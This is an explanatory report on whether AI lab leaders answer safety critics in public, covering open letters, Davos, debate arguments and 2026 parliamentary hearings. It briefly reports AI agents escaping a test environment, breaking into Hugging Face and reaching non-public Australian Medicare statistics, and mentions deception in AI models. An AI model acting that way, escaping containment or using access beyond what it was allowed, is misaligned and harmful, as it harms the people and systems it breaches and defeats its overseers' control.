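# AI lab leaders and AI safety advocates: who answers critics in public, and whose motives are known

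## Who the lab leaders and safety advocates are, and how they came to disagree

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of their leaders have said publicly that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, a danger known in the field as extinction risk, and have kept building it. Safety advocates are people and groups outside lab management who argue for limits on AI because of catastrophic risk. Many want lab leaders to publicly defend their decision to build advanced AI, in front of people who disagree with it. The two sides also question each other's motives. They have known each other for a long time, and several of the labs grew out of the same small circle of people who worried about AI before it worked well.

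### The people and the organizations

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with Elon Musk and several others in 2015, and now runs it. Dario Amodei worked there before co-founding Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London and now leads Google DeepMind, which combines DeepMind with Google Brain, another Google research lab.

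Musk left OpenAI's board and later started a competitor, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He and Altman had competed for OpenAI's top job in 2017, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Two co-founders told Musk by email that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms humans). Altman's later decision to keep OpenAI's best systems closed also angered Musk, according to The Verge Today (2024). The fifth leader, Mark Zuckerberg, is chief executive of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Yann LeCun, a well-known skeptic of extinction risk, worked there for years.

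Among the advocates, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was warning about smarter-than-human AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, works to reduce what its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* calls "societal-scale" risks. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, is best known for its open letters. Protest groups came later, including PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, PauseAI's core demand is an international pause on frontier training until developers can prove it safe.

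Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the advocates much of their scientific standing. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. LeCun disagrees with the advocates, so the award doesn't show which side experts are on.

### How the labs grew out of the same circle

DeepMind made its early connections through people who took the dangers of AI seriously. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that he met one of his co-founders, Shane Legg, at a lecture on AI safety, and approached his first financial backer, Peter Thiel, at a Singularity summit, where futurists discussed machines that would outsmart people (excerpted in *WilliamKiely's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong). *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*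 (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind co-founder and helping connect the company to Thiel. Another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025).

Altman wrote two essays about the danger in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. In them, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued, much as MIRI did, that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, because most goals could make use of resources that humans currently use. In the second essay, he called for regulation, asking governments to monitor the companies doing this work, require safeguards such as developing advanced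 systems only on computers cut off from any network, and pay for safety research. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts, and also Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director.

By May Altman was making a different case to Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email in which he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes emails in which two OpenAI co-founders recalled Musk's concern that DeepMind's chief, Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". DeepMind had meanwhile tried to keep Musk close. In 2015, by Mallaby's account, it gave him the honor of convening a private meeting on AI oversight at his headquarters in Hawthorne,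 California. Musk listened to the DeepMind founders' presentations and then set up a rival with Altman.

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's leaders Yudkowsky and Soares write that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two founded OpenAI and told them the idea seemed "foolish and likely to increase danger". They also say they urged Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, not to push for ever larger AI systems, the work that led to today's language models. This is their own account, written with hindsight. But Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, was among Altman's readers, which at least confirms that the two were in touch that year.

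Other advocates welcomed the new company. Musk had pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and, as WilliamKiely remembers it, Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* presented OpenAI's creation as good news for safety. People at OpenAI also used the advocates' language. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk in 2018 that "we're not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". WilliamKiely concludes that the safety community helped create OpenAI, but that competitors to DeepMind would probably have appeared anyway.

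The two sides agreed about the danger but drew opposite conclusions from it. Altman argued to Musk that someone would build superhuman AI whatever anyone did, and that if the result depended on who built it first, people who cared about safety should try to be in front. He kept to the first claim after OpenAI had become a leading lab. *Governance of superintelligence*, a post on OpenAI's site by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, argued that stopping superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task) would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

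Advocates who want a ban deny that the outcome is inevitable. They can also reply that acting on the argument makes the outcome more likely, since every safety-minded newcomer adds a competitor to the race. The companies' history gives this reply some support. OpenAI began as an answer to DeepMind, and Musk later founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. But this history doesn't show that governments could have enforced a ban in 2015, or could now.

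### Three open letters

Between 2023 and 2025, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety used three public statements to ask the lab leaders to take a position. The Future of Life Institute wrote the first and third, and the Center for AI Safety wrote the second.

| Letter | What it asked for | Which of the five leaders signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a government moratorium if they would not | Musk |
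| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Recognition that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | None |

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the one text that placed no restriction on them, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the sentence does not describe the risks, propose a remedy or name anyone who should act. Even so, the center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta, although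 a few Meta employees had.

The pause letter, by contrast, would have required a sacrifice from a handful of companies. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter left most AI research and existing products alone and addressed only "a very small pool" of developers. Three of the people running such companies refused to sign. Musk did sign, but xAI had not yet released a model and had little to pause. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was known for image generation, also signed, according to *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*. The Decoder reported that three DeepMind researchers signed but their chief executive did not.

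Lab leaders and safety advocates moved further apart with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which went on to collect more than 71,000 signatures. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, listed Hinton and Bengio among the signers, along with royalty, actors and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and named Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies pursuing superintelligence.

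A leader who honestly thought that a pause would backfire would have signed the same things as one acting out of self-interest, and Hassabis says he did think a pause would backfire. He told Mallaby that only the companies that signed would have stopped, while a useful pause would need someone to monitor it and the whole world to take part, including China. He also thought a pause could make matters worse. If chips and data centers kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, a talented programmer at home might have the computing power of a whole data center by the end of it, and the race would restart with far more competitors. Hassabis said that in 2023 there were only a few leading developers, and "we all know each other".

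Some of these objections apply to the letter better than others. The letter recognized the problem of participation, calling for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all key actors, but it offered no way to bring in China. The worry about accumulating hardware is a good argument against a long moratorium that leaves chip production alone, but a much weaker one against a six-month pause. Mallaby partly sides with Hassabis, saying that a pause by itself would not have achieved much, and he points out that Yudkowsky also refused to sign, for nearly the opposite reason. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down frontier development altogether, and thought countries should be willing to bomb data centers that defied the ban. Since people refused to sign for such different reasons, a missing signature is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

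Hassabis did sign the extinction statement, after some hesitation. He would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but he thought it important that credible people contradict those who saw no risk at all, and had LeCun particularly in mind. Tegmark, who organized the pause letter, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. Hassabis used the same phrase to express the same worry at an event that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described, where he also called for "smart regulation".

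### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 the disagreement moved inside the companies. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Altman called "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). A week later, employees of the frontier labs published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A copy of the list from the day of publication, posted online by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), has 533 names from Anthropic,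 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised it for keeping its language vague enough to attract senior signers (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). MIRI's Soares considered the vagueness a problem and called the text "softpedaling". The letter goes further than the 2023 extinction statement because it calls for a means of slowing down, but like that statement it leaves the labs free to carry on for now.

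A lab leader can sign a letter acknowledging the danger without having to face anyone who thinks the company should stop. The signature doesn't show which leaders answer critics, or which of the advocates who challenge them do. Outsiders also can't learn a leader's motives from it, since an executive who sincerely believed in building advanced AI first and one who mainly wanted to win could have signed all the same letters.

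## What counts as answering critics, and whether lab leaders owe it

AI safety advocates want critics, journalists, legislators or the public to be able to question lab leaders and get answers on the record. Lab leaders already speak in public constantly, through essays, keynotes and long interviews, but a leader can spend a year on stage without giving anyone that chance.

### A scale of public engagement

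How much access an appearance gives depends on who picks the questions, whether the questioner can follow up, whether a false answer carries a penalty, and whether there is a record.

The choice of questions probably matters most, because a speaker who sets the agenda can be honest and still never address what worries critics. Follow-up matters because a practiced speaker has a ready answer to almost any opening question, and only the second or third question gets past it. A penalty gives people a reason to be accurate even when it's awkward. A record lets people who weren't in the room compare what a leader promised with what the company later did.

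The table runs from the least demanding form to the most demanding.

| Form | Who picks the questions | Follow-up | Penalty for a false answer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynote | The speaker | A few audience questions at most | Reputation only | Usually a video |
| Essay | The author | None that the author has to answer | Reputation only | Permanent and exact |
| Friendly interview | A sympathetic host | Possible, seldom pressing | Reputation only | Recording, sometimes edited |
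| Conversation between lab leaders | A moderator | Possible, but neither guest gains by pressing the other | Reputation only | Recording |
| Hostile interview | A skeptical journalist | Yes | Reputation only | Recording, sometimes edited |
| Debate with a critic | The critic, within an agreed topic | Yes, from someone who knows the subject | Reputation only, with the critic there to point out errors | Recording |
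| Sworn testimony | Legislators or opposing lawyers | Yes, within time limits | Possible prosecution for perjury | Official transcript |

Hostile interviews, debates and much sworn testimony involve adversarial questioning, in which the questioner disagrees, chooses the questions and can follow up. Lying under oath is a crime, but only if the speaker knows the statement is false. A chief executive who tells a committee that the benefits of AI outweigh its dangers is giving an opinion, which a prosecutor couldn't test. Legislators may also be friendly, or know little about AI. An oath is most useful for questions of fact, such as what a company knew about a dangerous model and when. A well-prepared critic would probably get a fuller answer than a committee would on whether the company should be building advanced AI at all.

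### Two leaders at Davos

On January 20, 2026, Amodei and Hassabis appeared together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, in a session that Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) lists at 30 minutes. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked the questions. Some outlets presented it as a contest. Gee's newsletter *Letters #314/315* (2026) ran a transcript under a headline saying the two "debate" what comes after AGI, and Kahn's *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026) called the week's AI talks a clash. The Forum called the session a conversation, which is more accurate. AiNews' *Davos 2026 Recap* (2026) also put "debate" in its headline, but explained that the two men differed over how fast AGI would arrive and took its arrival for granted.

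The World Economic Forum's transcript shows that Minton Beddoes did press them at times. Amodei expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did, said he would prefer the slower timeline, and asked why the labs couldn't slow down to match it. "Well, you could just slow down," she said. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out." A critic would have asked what the two of them had worked out so far, but Minton Beddoes asked about the US government's reasons for selling the chips.

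She also did not pursue some questions. She told Amodei that she would not ask what would happen to AI companies that researchers don't lead, "because I know you won't answer it". She described a malign, all-powerful AI as something "doomers" worry about, noted that both guests had been skeptical of doomers, and asked whether recent signs of deception in AI models had changed their minds. Amodei said Anthropic had taken the risk seriously from the beginning, but he rejected the view that doom was unavoidable or the most likely outcome. She then asked Hassabis more broadly whether he had become more hopeful or more worried. He called the technical risk "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He had just conceded that they might have neither, but nobody asked him what would happen in that case.

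The question closest to a critic's came from the audience in the closing minutes. According to Digital Watch, the co-founder of a company planning data centers in space asked whether the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilizations, was the best argument for doom. Hassabis replied that AI that had destroyed its makers would still leave visible structures across the galaxy, and we don't see those either.

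Bengio, a qualified critic who had signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, was also in Davos, and the World Economic Forum's podcast host interviewed him separately about the dangers. Organizers choose who appears on each panel, so his absence from the stage doesn't show that Amodei or Hassabis avoided him. The session was still of some use, because the heads of two frontier labs both said on the record that they would like AI to advance more slowly, and critics can now quote them.

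### The summer essays

In June and July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compared the three. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, similar to the one that polices American stockbrokers. In the Financial Times, Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

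These are substantial proposals, and an essay leaves a more exact record than any interview. But an essayist also chooses which objections to answer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives considerable attention to people who think regulation does harm. He grants that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a law written too early may miss the real dangers while creating pointless paperwork. He gives much less attention to people who think his company should stop. He allows that AI may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than it resembles airplanes, and that harsher rules might then be necessary, but adds that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

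In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis names no critics. He writes that nobody knows what will happen, that experts disagree and that the stakes are very high, and concludes that "proceeding with cautious optimism is the sensible and correct strategy". Advocates start from the same uncertainty and stakes and conclude that the labs should stop. Hassabis may have a good reason for preferring his conclusion, but he doesn't give one in the essay. He does say that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary, but he leaves open who would decide and on what evidence.

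The response came mostly from peers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's plan, and according to Fortune (2026), so did the heads of Block and Box. Hassabis had already sought support in private. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an interview timed to the launch, he described what he was hearing from the Trump administration as "very positive". Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say Bloomberg reported three days after the essay came out that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template. So an essay can influence policy within a week without its author having to answer critics who think the whole project is a mistake.

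Arguments on social media give critics a better chance, since anyone can reply in public. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei posted on X in August that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. In the dispute that followed, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the idea of a regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. This was open disagreement with a hostile and influential critic, but Sacks thinks Amodei wants too much regulation. Arguing with him does not answer the people who think Amodei is building something that could kill them.

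### Ben Pace's argument for a duty to debate

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, argued for a stronger obligation in a thread on the site. The thread has more than 40 comments, mostly from his dispute with one other commenter. His argument has six premises.

1. The leaders of frontier labs believe that what they are building might kill everyone.
2. The people at risk never agreed to it.
3. The leaders are becoming very rich and powerful by doing it.
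4. Anyone with power over people who did not grant it owes them basic respect, which includes engaging with those who say the power is hurting them.
5. Nothing else holds the leaders to account, since they face no fines or criminal penalties for taking the risk.
6. A leader can't answer eight billion people, but can answer a few who make the objection well. Pace suggests Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

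Pace concludes that each leader should publicly debate a critic of this standing at least once, about why they are building advanced AI and whether the outcome will be good. He considers this the minimum and would like far more.

Pace thinks that disaster is the default outcome, but a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone would be enough for his argument. The duty to answer critics comes from imposing the risk on people who had no say, so it would hold even if the critics turned out to be wrong. It also doesn't depend much on profit, since a leader who took no salary would be imposing the same risk on the same people. But the money does give leaders a motive to persuade themselves that the risk is smaller than it is.

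Taken literally, the premise about belief would let a leader escape the duty to answer critics by denying the danger, a problem Pace doesn't address. It would also put the heaviest duty on the leaders who have been most candid about the danger, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement and Zuckerberg did not. The argument works better if the duty depends on whether many serious experts think the risk is real. Zuckerberg would then owe an answer too, and his answer could be that the experts are wrong.

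Citizens can be said to consent to ordinary products through the governments that allow them, since the law has had decades to catch up. The same argument is much less convincing for AI labs because, as Amodei writes, AI can go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the years that Congress can take to act.

The premise that nothing else holds leaders to account is no longer entirely true. Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. These laws help the public see how a company handles risk, but they don't require its leader to justify taking the risk. A regulator with the power to block dangerous models, which Amodei proposes, would weaken Pace's case considerably more, because an official could then demand an explanation and act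 if it was inadequate.

### Staff answers, shared danger and empty promises

The commenter who argued with Pace thought the labs were already answering their critics through the people best qualified to do it. DeepMind's alignment team, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, had published a response to Yudkowsky's arguments. Anthropic had put someone who regularly discussed these questions on LessWrong in charge of a team that stress-tests its safety plans. The commenter said that a sound argument doesn't become sounder when a chief executive repeats it, and compared the leader to a king who vaccinates his subjects, because what matters is whether the vaccine works and the king's endorsement can't change that.

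Pace replied that DeepMind's researchers had said explicitly that they weren't speaking for the company's leadership, and that they had no power to commit it to anything. He wanted an answer from the people who had that power. The two were partly talking about different questions. Whether a safety technique works is a technical question, and a chief executive may be the wrong person to ask. But only someone with authority over the decision can explain why a company goes ahead when its own researchers can't rule out catastrophe. So staff can do much of the work of answering critics, but the leader has to explain that decision, or at least publicly adopt an explanation somebody else wrote.

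The commenter also counted several essays by lab leaders as implicit justifications, including Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about the good AI could do. Pace didn't accept this, because the critics he had named already agree that the benefits could be enormous.

The commenter's favorite argument was that leaders have a strong reason to be careful, because they and their families would die along with everyone else. Pace answered that people are good at not thinking about distant dangers when money, status and interesting work give them reasons not to, and that higher stakes usually increase the pressure to rationalize. He mentioned politicians whose pandemic policies made life worse for their own families. The commenter accepted that glory could bias people, but doubted that it could make so many of them underestimate such a large risk.

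Even an unbiased leader might accept a risk that others would refuse, because the leader gains more if things go well. Suppose someone values success at *B* and survival at *L*, and puts the probability of disaster at *p*. Going ahead looks worthwhile to them when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). A founder who values success as much as survival would accept any risk below 50%. A bystander who values survival as much as the founder does, but success only one-ninth as much, would refuse any risk above 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show why one person shouldn't decide for another who stands to gain much less.

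Fear of dying also gives leaders little reason to stop if they believe, as Altman told Musk in 2015, that someone will build the technology anyway. A leader who expects a 12% chance of extinction if a rival builds it first, and 10% if their own company does, will keep building out of self-preservation. The fact that lab leaders share the danger is good evidence that they don't expect to kill everyone, but it doesn't show that their estimate is right or that the rest of the world should accept it. They therefore still owe their critics an answer.

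The commenter's stronger point was that a debate binds nobody. A leader could lose badly to Bengio and go back to training models the next day, with no legal consequence. Pace said he would welcome other mechanisms, including criminal penalties, and regarded public argument as the least a leader could do. Interviews and shareholder meetings do not force a chief executive to change course either, but their questions are still useful because an employee, a journalist or a court can later compare the answers with what the company did. Still, anyone who wants leaders to face consequences needs more than a debate. That is a reason to add sworn testimony, where the law punishes at least some false answers.

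### Alexander, Pinker and the case against live debate

The last objection is that live debate rewards performance over truth. A dispute in autumn 2026 between Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker offers some evidence. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity. Pinker is a psychologist who has called most such scenarios preposterous. Neither runs a lab or decides what one builds, so their dispute bears on the format but not on what a lab leader owes critics.

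On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to defend his views "in public against someone who will push back". Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, favor whoever has the best one-liners, and turn a disagreement into a struggle for dominance, with a result that depends on who bought tickets. He had taken part in only one such debate, which opened with the writer Malcolm Gladwell calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't think anyone had learned much.

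Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that in-person debates are bad for finding the truth but said that hadn't been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonorable, and he wanted to read it back to him on stage, sentence by sentence, and watch him try to defend it. Podcasters and debating societies had sent Alexander many offers to host, which tends to support Pinker's description of such debates.

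After losing his debate, Alexander answered Pinker's arguments one at a time in writing. He went back to a 2022 discussion of why AI models failed at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two on a table. Alexander says Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, and that GPT-4 then got the sum right. Because he was writing a letter, Alexander could reproduce the passage. If he had raised it on stage, Pinker could have said he didn't remember it or had meant something else, and the audience would have had no way to check.

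Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared in Quillette on November 23, nine weeks after the challenge, with a listed reading time of 52 minutes. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, took half a point off Pinker for length and accused both men of evasion. Robbins also noticed their broad agreement that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They still disagreed about what kind of thing machine intelligence is, which a vote on whether AI will kill us would have hidden.

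So Pinker was right about the format, at least in this case. Writing gave both men time to quote accurately and find out where they really differed. Pace's thread is further evidence, since it ended on friendly terms with both sides restating what they still disagreed about. But both exchanges were among people who enjoy writing long arguments for free. A lab leader's communications department can draft a polite letter that leaves out any question with no good answer. Live questioning makes that harder, because the critic notices the omission and asks again. It also shows whether the leader, and not just the staff, has thought about the problem.

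Most of what Pinker dislikes comes from running the event as a competition. A critic and a lab leader could exchange letters first, then meet for two hours without a motion, a vote or a live audience, with the critic asking about whatever the letters left unanswered. Both sides would publish the full transcript. This would take a leader a few days, which is little to ask if even a small part of the extinction warnings is true. The objections defeat Pace's demand for a conventional debate, but they don't refute his claim that leaders owe their strongest critics an answer. An effective regulator could take over part of that duty, but it would still leave out the people who most want to question the leaders, because they think no regulator should license this technology at all.

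## Who has appeared, who has refused, and what a refusal shows

In late September 2026 an Australian Senate committee asked Altman and Amodei to answer questions in Canberra, and neither went. How much that counts against them depends on how long they had to prepare, what they offered instead, and whether someone with nothing to hide would have done the same.

### The Australian hearings

The Senate ordered the inquiry on May 13, before anyone knew of a hack. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) lists the inquiry's subjects: how well existing rules manage the growth of data centers, the government's deals with global AI companies, the effects on communities, water and energy, and "any other related matters".

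On June 18, while OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that the company learned of this in August but told the government only on September 10, in an email to a publicly available address. OpenAI said the agent had not reached any personal health records. After the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later in September, the Senate committee wrote to both chief executives and asked them to testify. *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (Stan, 2026) reported the request on September 26, and the hearing was on October 1.

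Both companies gave short notice as their reason. OpenAI said it could not arrange for its executives to appear in the time available. Anthropic also considered the invitation late and had asked for another date, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, which The Straits Times (2026) ran as *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing*. OpenAI didn't ask for another date, but said it would stay in touch if the committee scheduled more hearings. The committee's chair, the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, objected that "this can't all be done behind closed doors" (the Guardian, quoted in Stan, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026).

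OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different body, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which met in Sydney on October 6. By Stan's account, that committee, unlike the Senate one, had not asked for either chief executive. Altman turned down the Senate committee's request, but Pearlman wrote that he "declined to appear" before the joint committee.

Short notice is a believable reason, since both men had about a week at most and Canberra is most of a day's travel from San Francisco. Other facts make it look less complete. A witness can give evidence by video, and Amodei had been to Canberra before, when he met the prime minister, the treasurer and a roomful of politicians and spoke on stage with the head of a think tank, according to Capital Brief's *Mr Amodei goes to Canberra*. At an earlier hearing, where artists objected to a copyright exception for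 AI training, Hanson-Young said OpenAI had not responded to an invitation at all, Startup Daily reported.

Kwon began his appearance at the Sydney hearing with an apology, but he also made useful admissions, which Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) recounts. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and conceded that this had been a mistake. He agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. He also said that the share of the company's computing power devoted to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Altman might have known less about the details than Kwon did.

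Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeffrey Bleich, its international special envoy. Orr said the company had looked for similar intrusions into Australian government systems and found none. He added that Anthropic would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as a dig at OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also sent representatives, who both warned against over-regulation, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026).

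The same report quotes a passage from Anthropic's written submission that a critic could have opened with. The company wrote that AI was gaining abilities faster than researchers were learning to control it, and that developers should therefore slow down. In the same submission, it asked Australia to adopt frontier models faster for defense and to let companies train them in the country, with exemptions from copyright law. Amodei could have explained how these requests fit together. Orr and Bleich could describe the company's policy, but they don't decide whether Anthropic trains its next model.

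Most of the questions reported in the news were about the hack. Near the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition member of parliament, gave Kwon 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers that AI was worth having. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Before the hearing, he had read a statement to reporters and taken no questions, so only the committee could ask him follow-up questions.

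Later that week the committee turned to banks, financial technology firms and data center companies. The Queenslander's *‘Narrow’ view of AI costing Australians, inquiry told* (2026) reports that an executive at the data center operator CDC complained beforehand that fears about AI, including that it was "here to end humanity", were being attached to every data center in the country. Coverage of the October hearings names Kwon, Orr and Bleich as the witnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not name either company's chief executive as a witness.

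On October 12 the joint committee sent the prime minister its early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts would learn things that no chief executive is likely to volunteer at a hearing, and their access wouldn't depend on anyone accepting an invitation. The final report, in November, supported building data centers and training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do so (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). Anthropic had asked to train models there. Its chief executive's absence from a different committee's hearing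 in Canberra may have lost the company goodwill, but it did not prevent the joint committee from endorsing the idea.

### Testimony in the US Senate

Altman and Amodei have both testified before the US Senate, and both did so in 2023 with well-qualified critics sitting beside them.

The National's *US Senate holds hearing on regulating AI* (2023) reported on Altman's first appearance, on May 16. Another witness was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about superhuman machine intelligence being a threat to humanity's existence, suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, but Marcus later told the senators he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what it was. Asked again, Altman said he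 feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

The answer was still vague, but without Marcus the hearing would have moved on after an answer about employment. The senator had clearly prepared for the hearing but still offered Altman an easy reading of Altman's own words, and Marcus noticed because he knew the subject.

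Amodei testified that July on a panel with Stuart Russell, one of the critics Pace wants lab leaders to debate. They answered the senators' questions but did not respond to each other. In *Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship*, Palazzolo judged the senators well informed by the usual standard of such hearings. As the title suggests, they stumped Anthropic with questions about its ties to Google, which had invested in it.

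When Altman returned on May 8, 2025, the panel included no such critic. The other witnesses were executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing firm CoreWeave, and all four witnesses urged a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*. In 2023 Altman had endorsed independent licensing for some AI models. In 2025, after control of the Senate had changed parties, he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

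When asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, should set standards for AI, Altman replied: "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* asked the obvious follow-up question of whether OpenAI itself planned to vet its systems before releasing them. Marcus or Russell might have asked that in the room, but the committee chooses its witnesses, so their absence was not Altman's doing. Anyone can use the official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-143* (2025), to compare his answers with those he gave two years earlier. Essays and interviews can also show a change of mind, but in a hearing a senator can cite the witness's earlier position and ask what changed.

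### The Security Council and meetings behind closed doors

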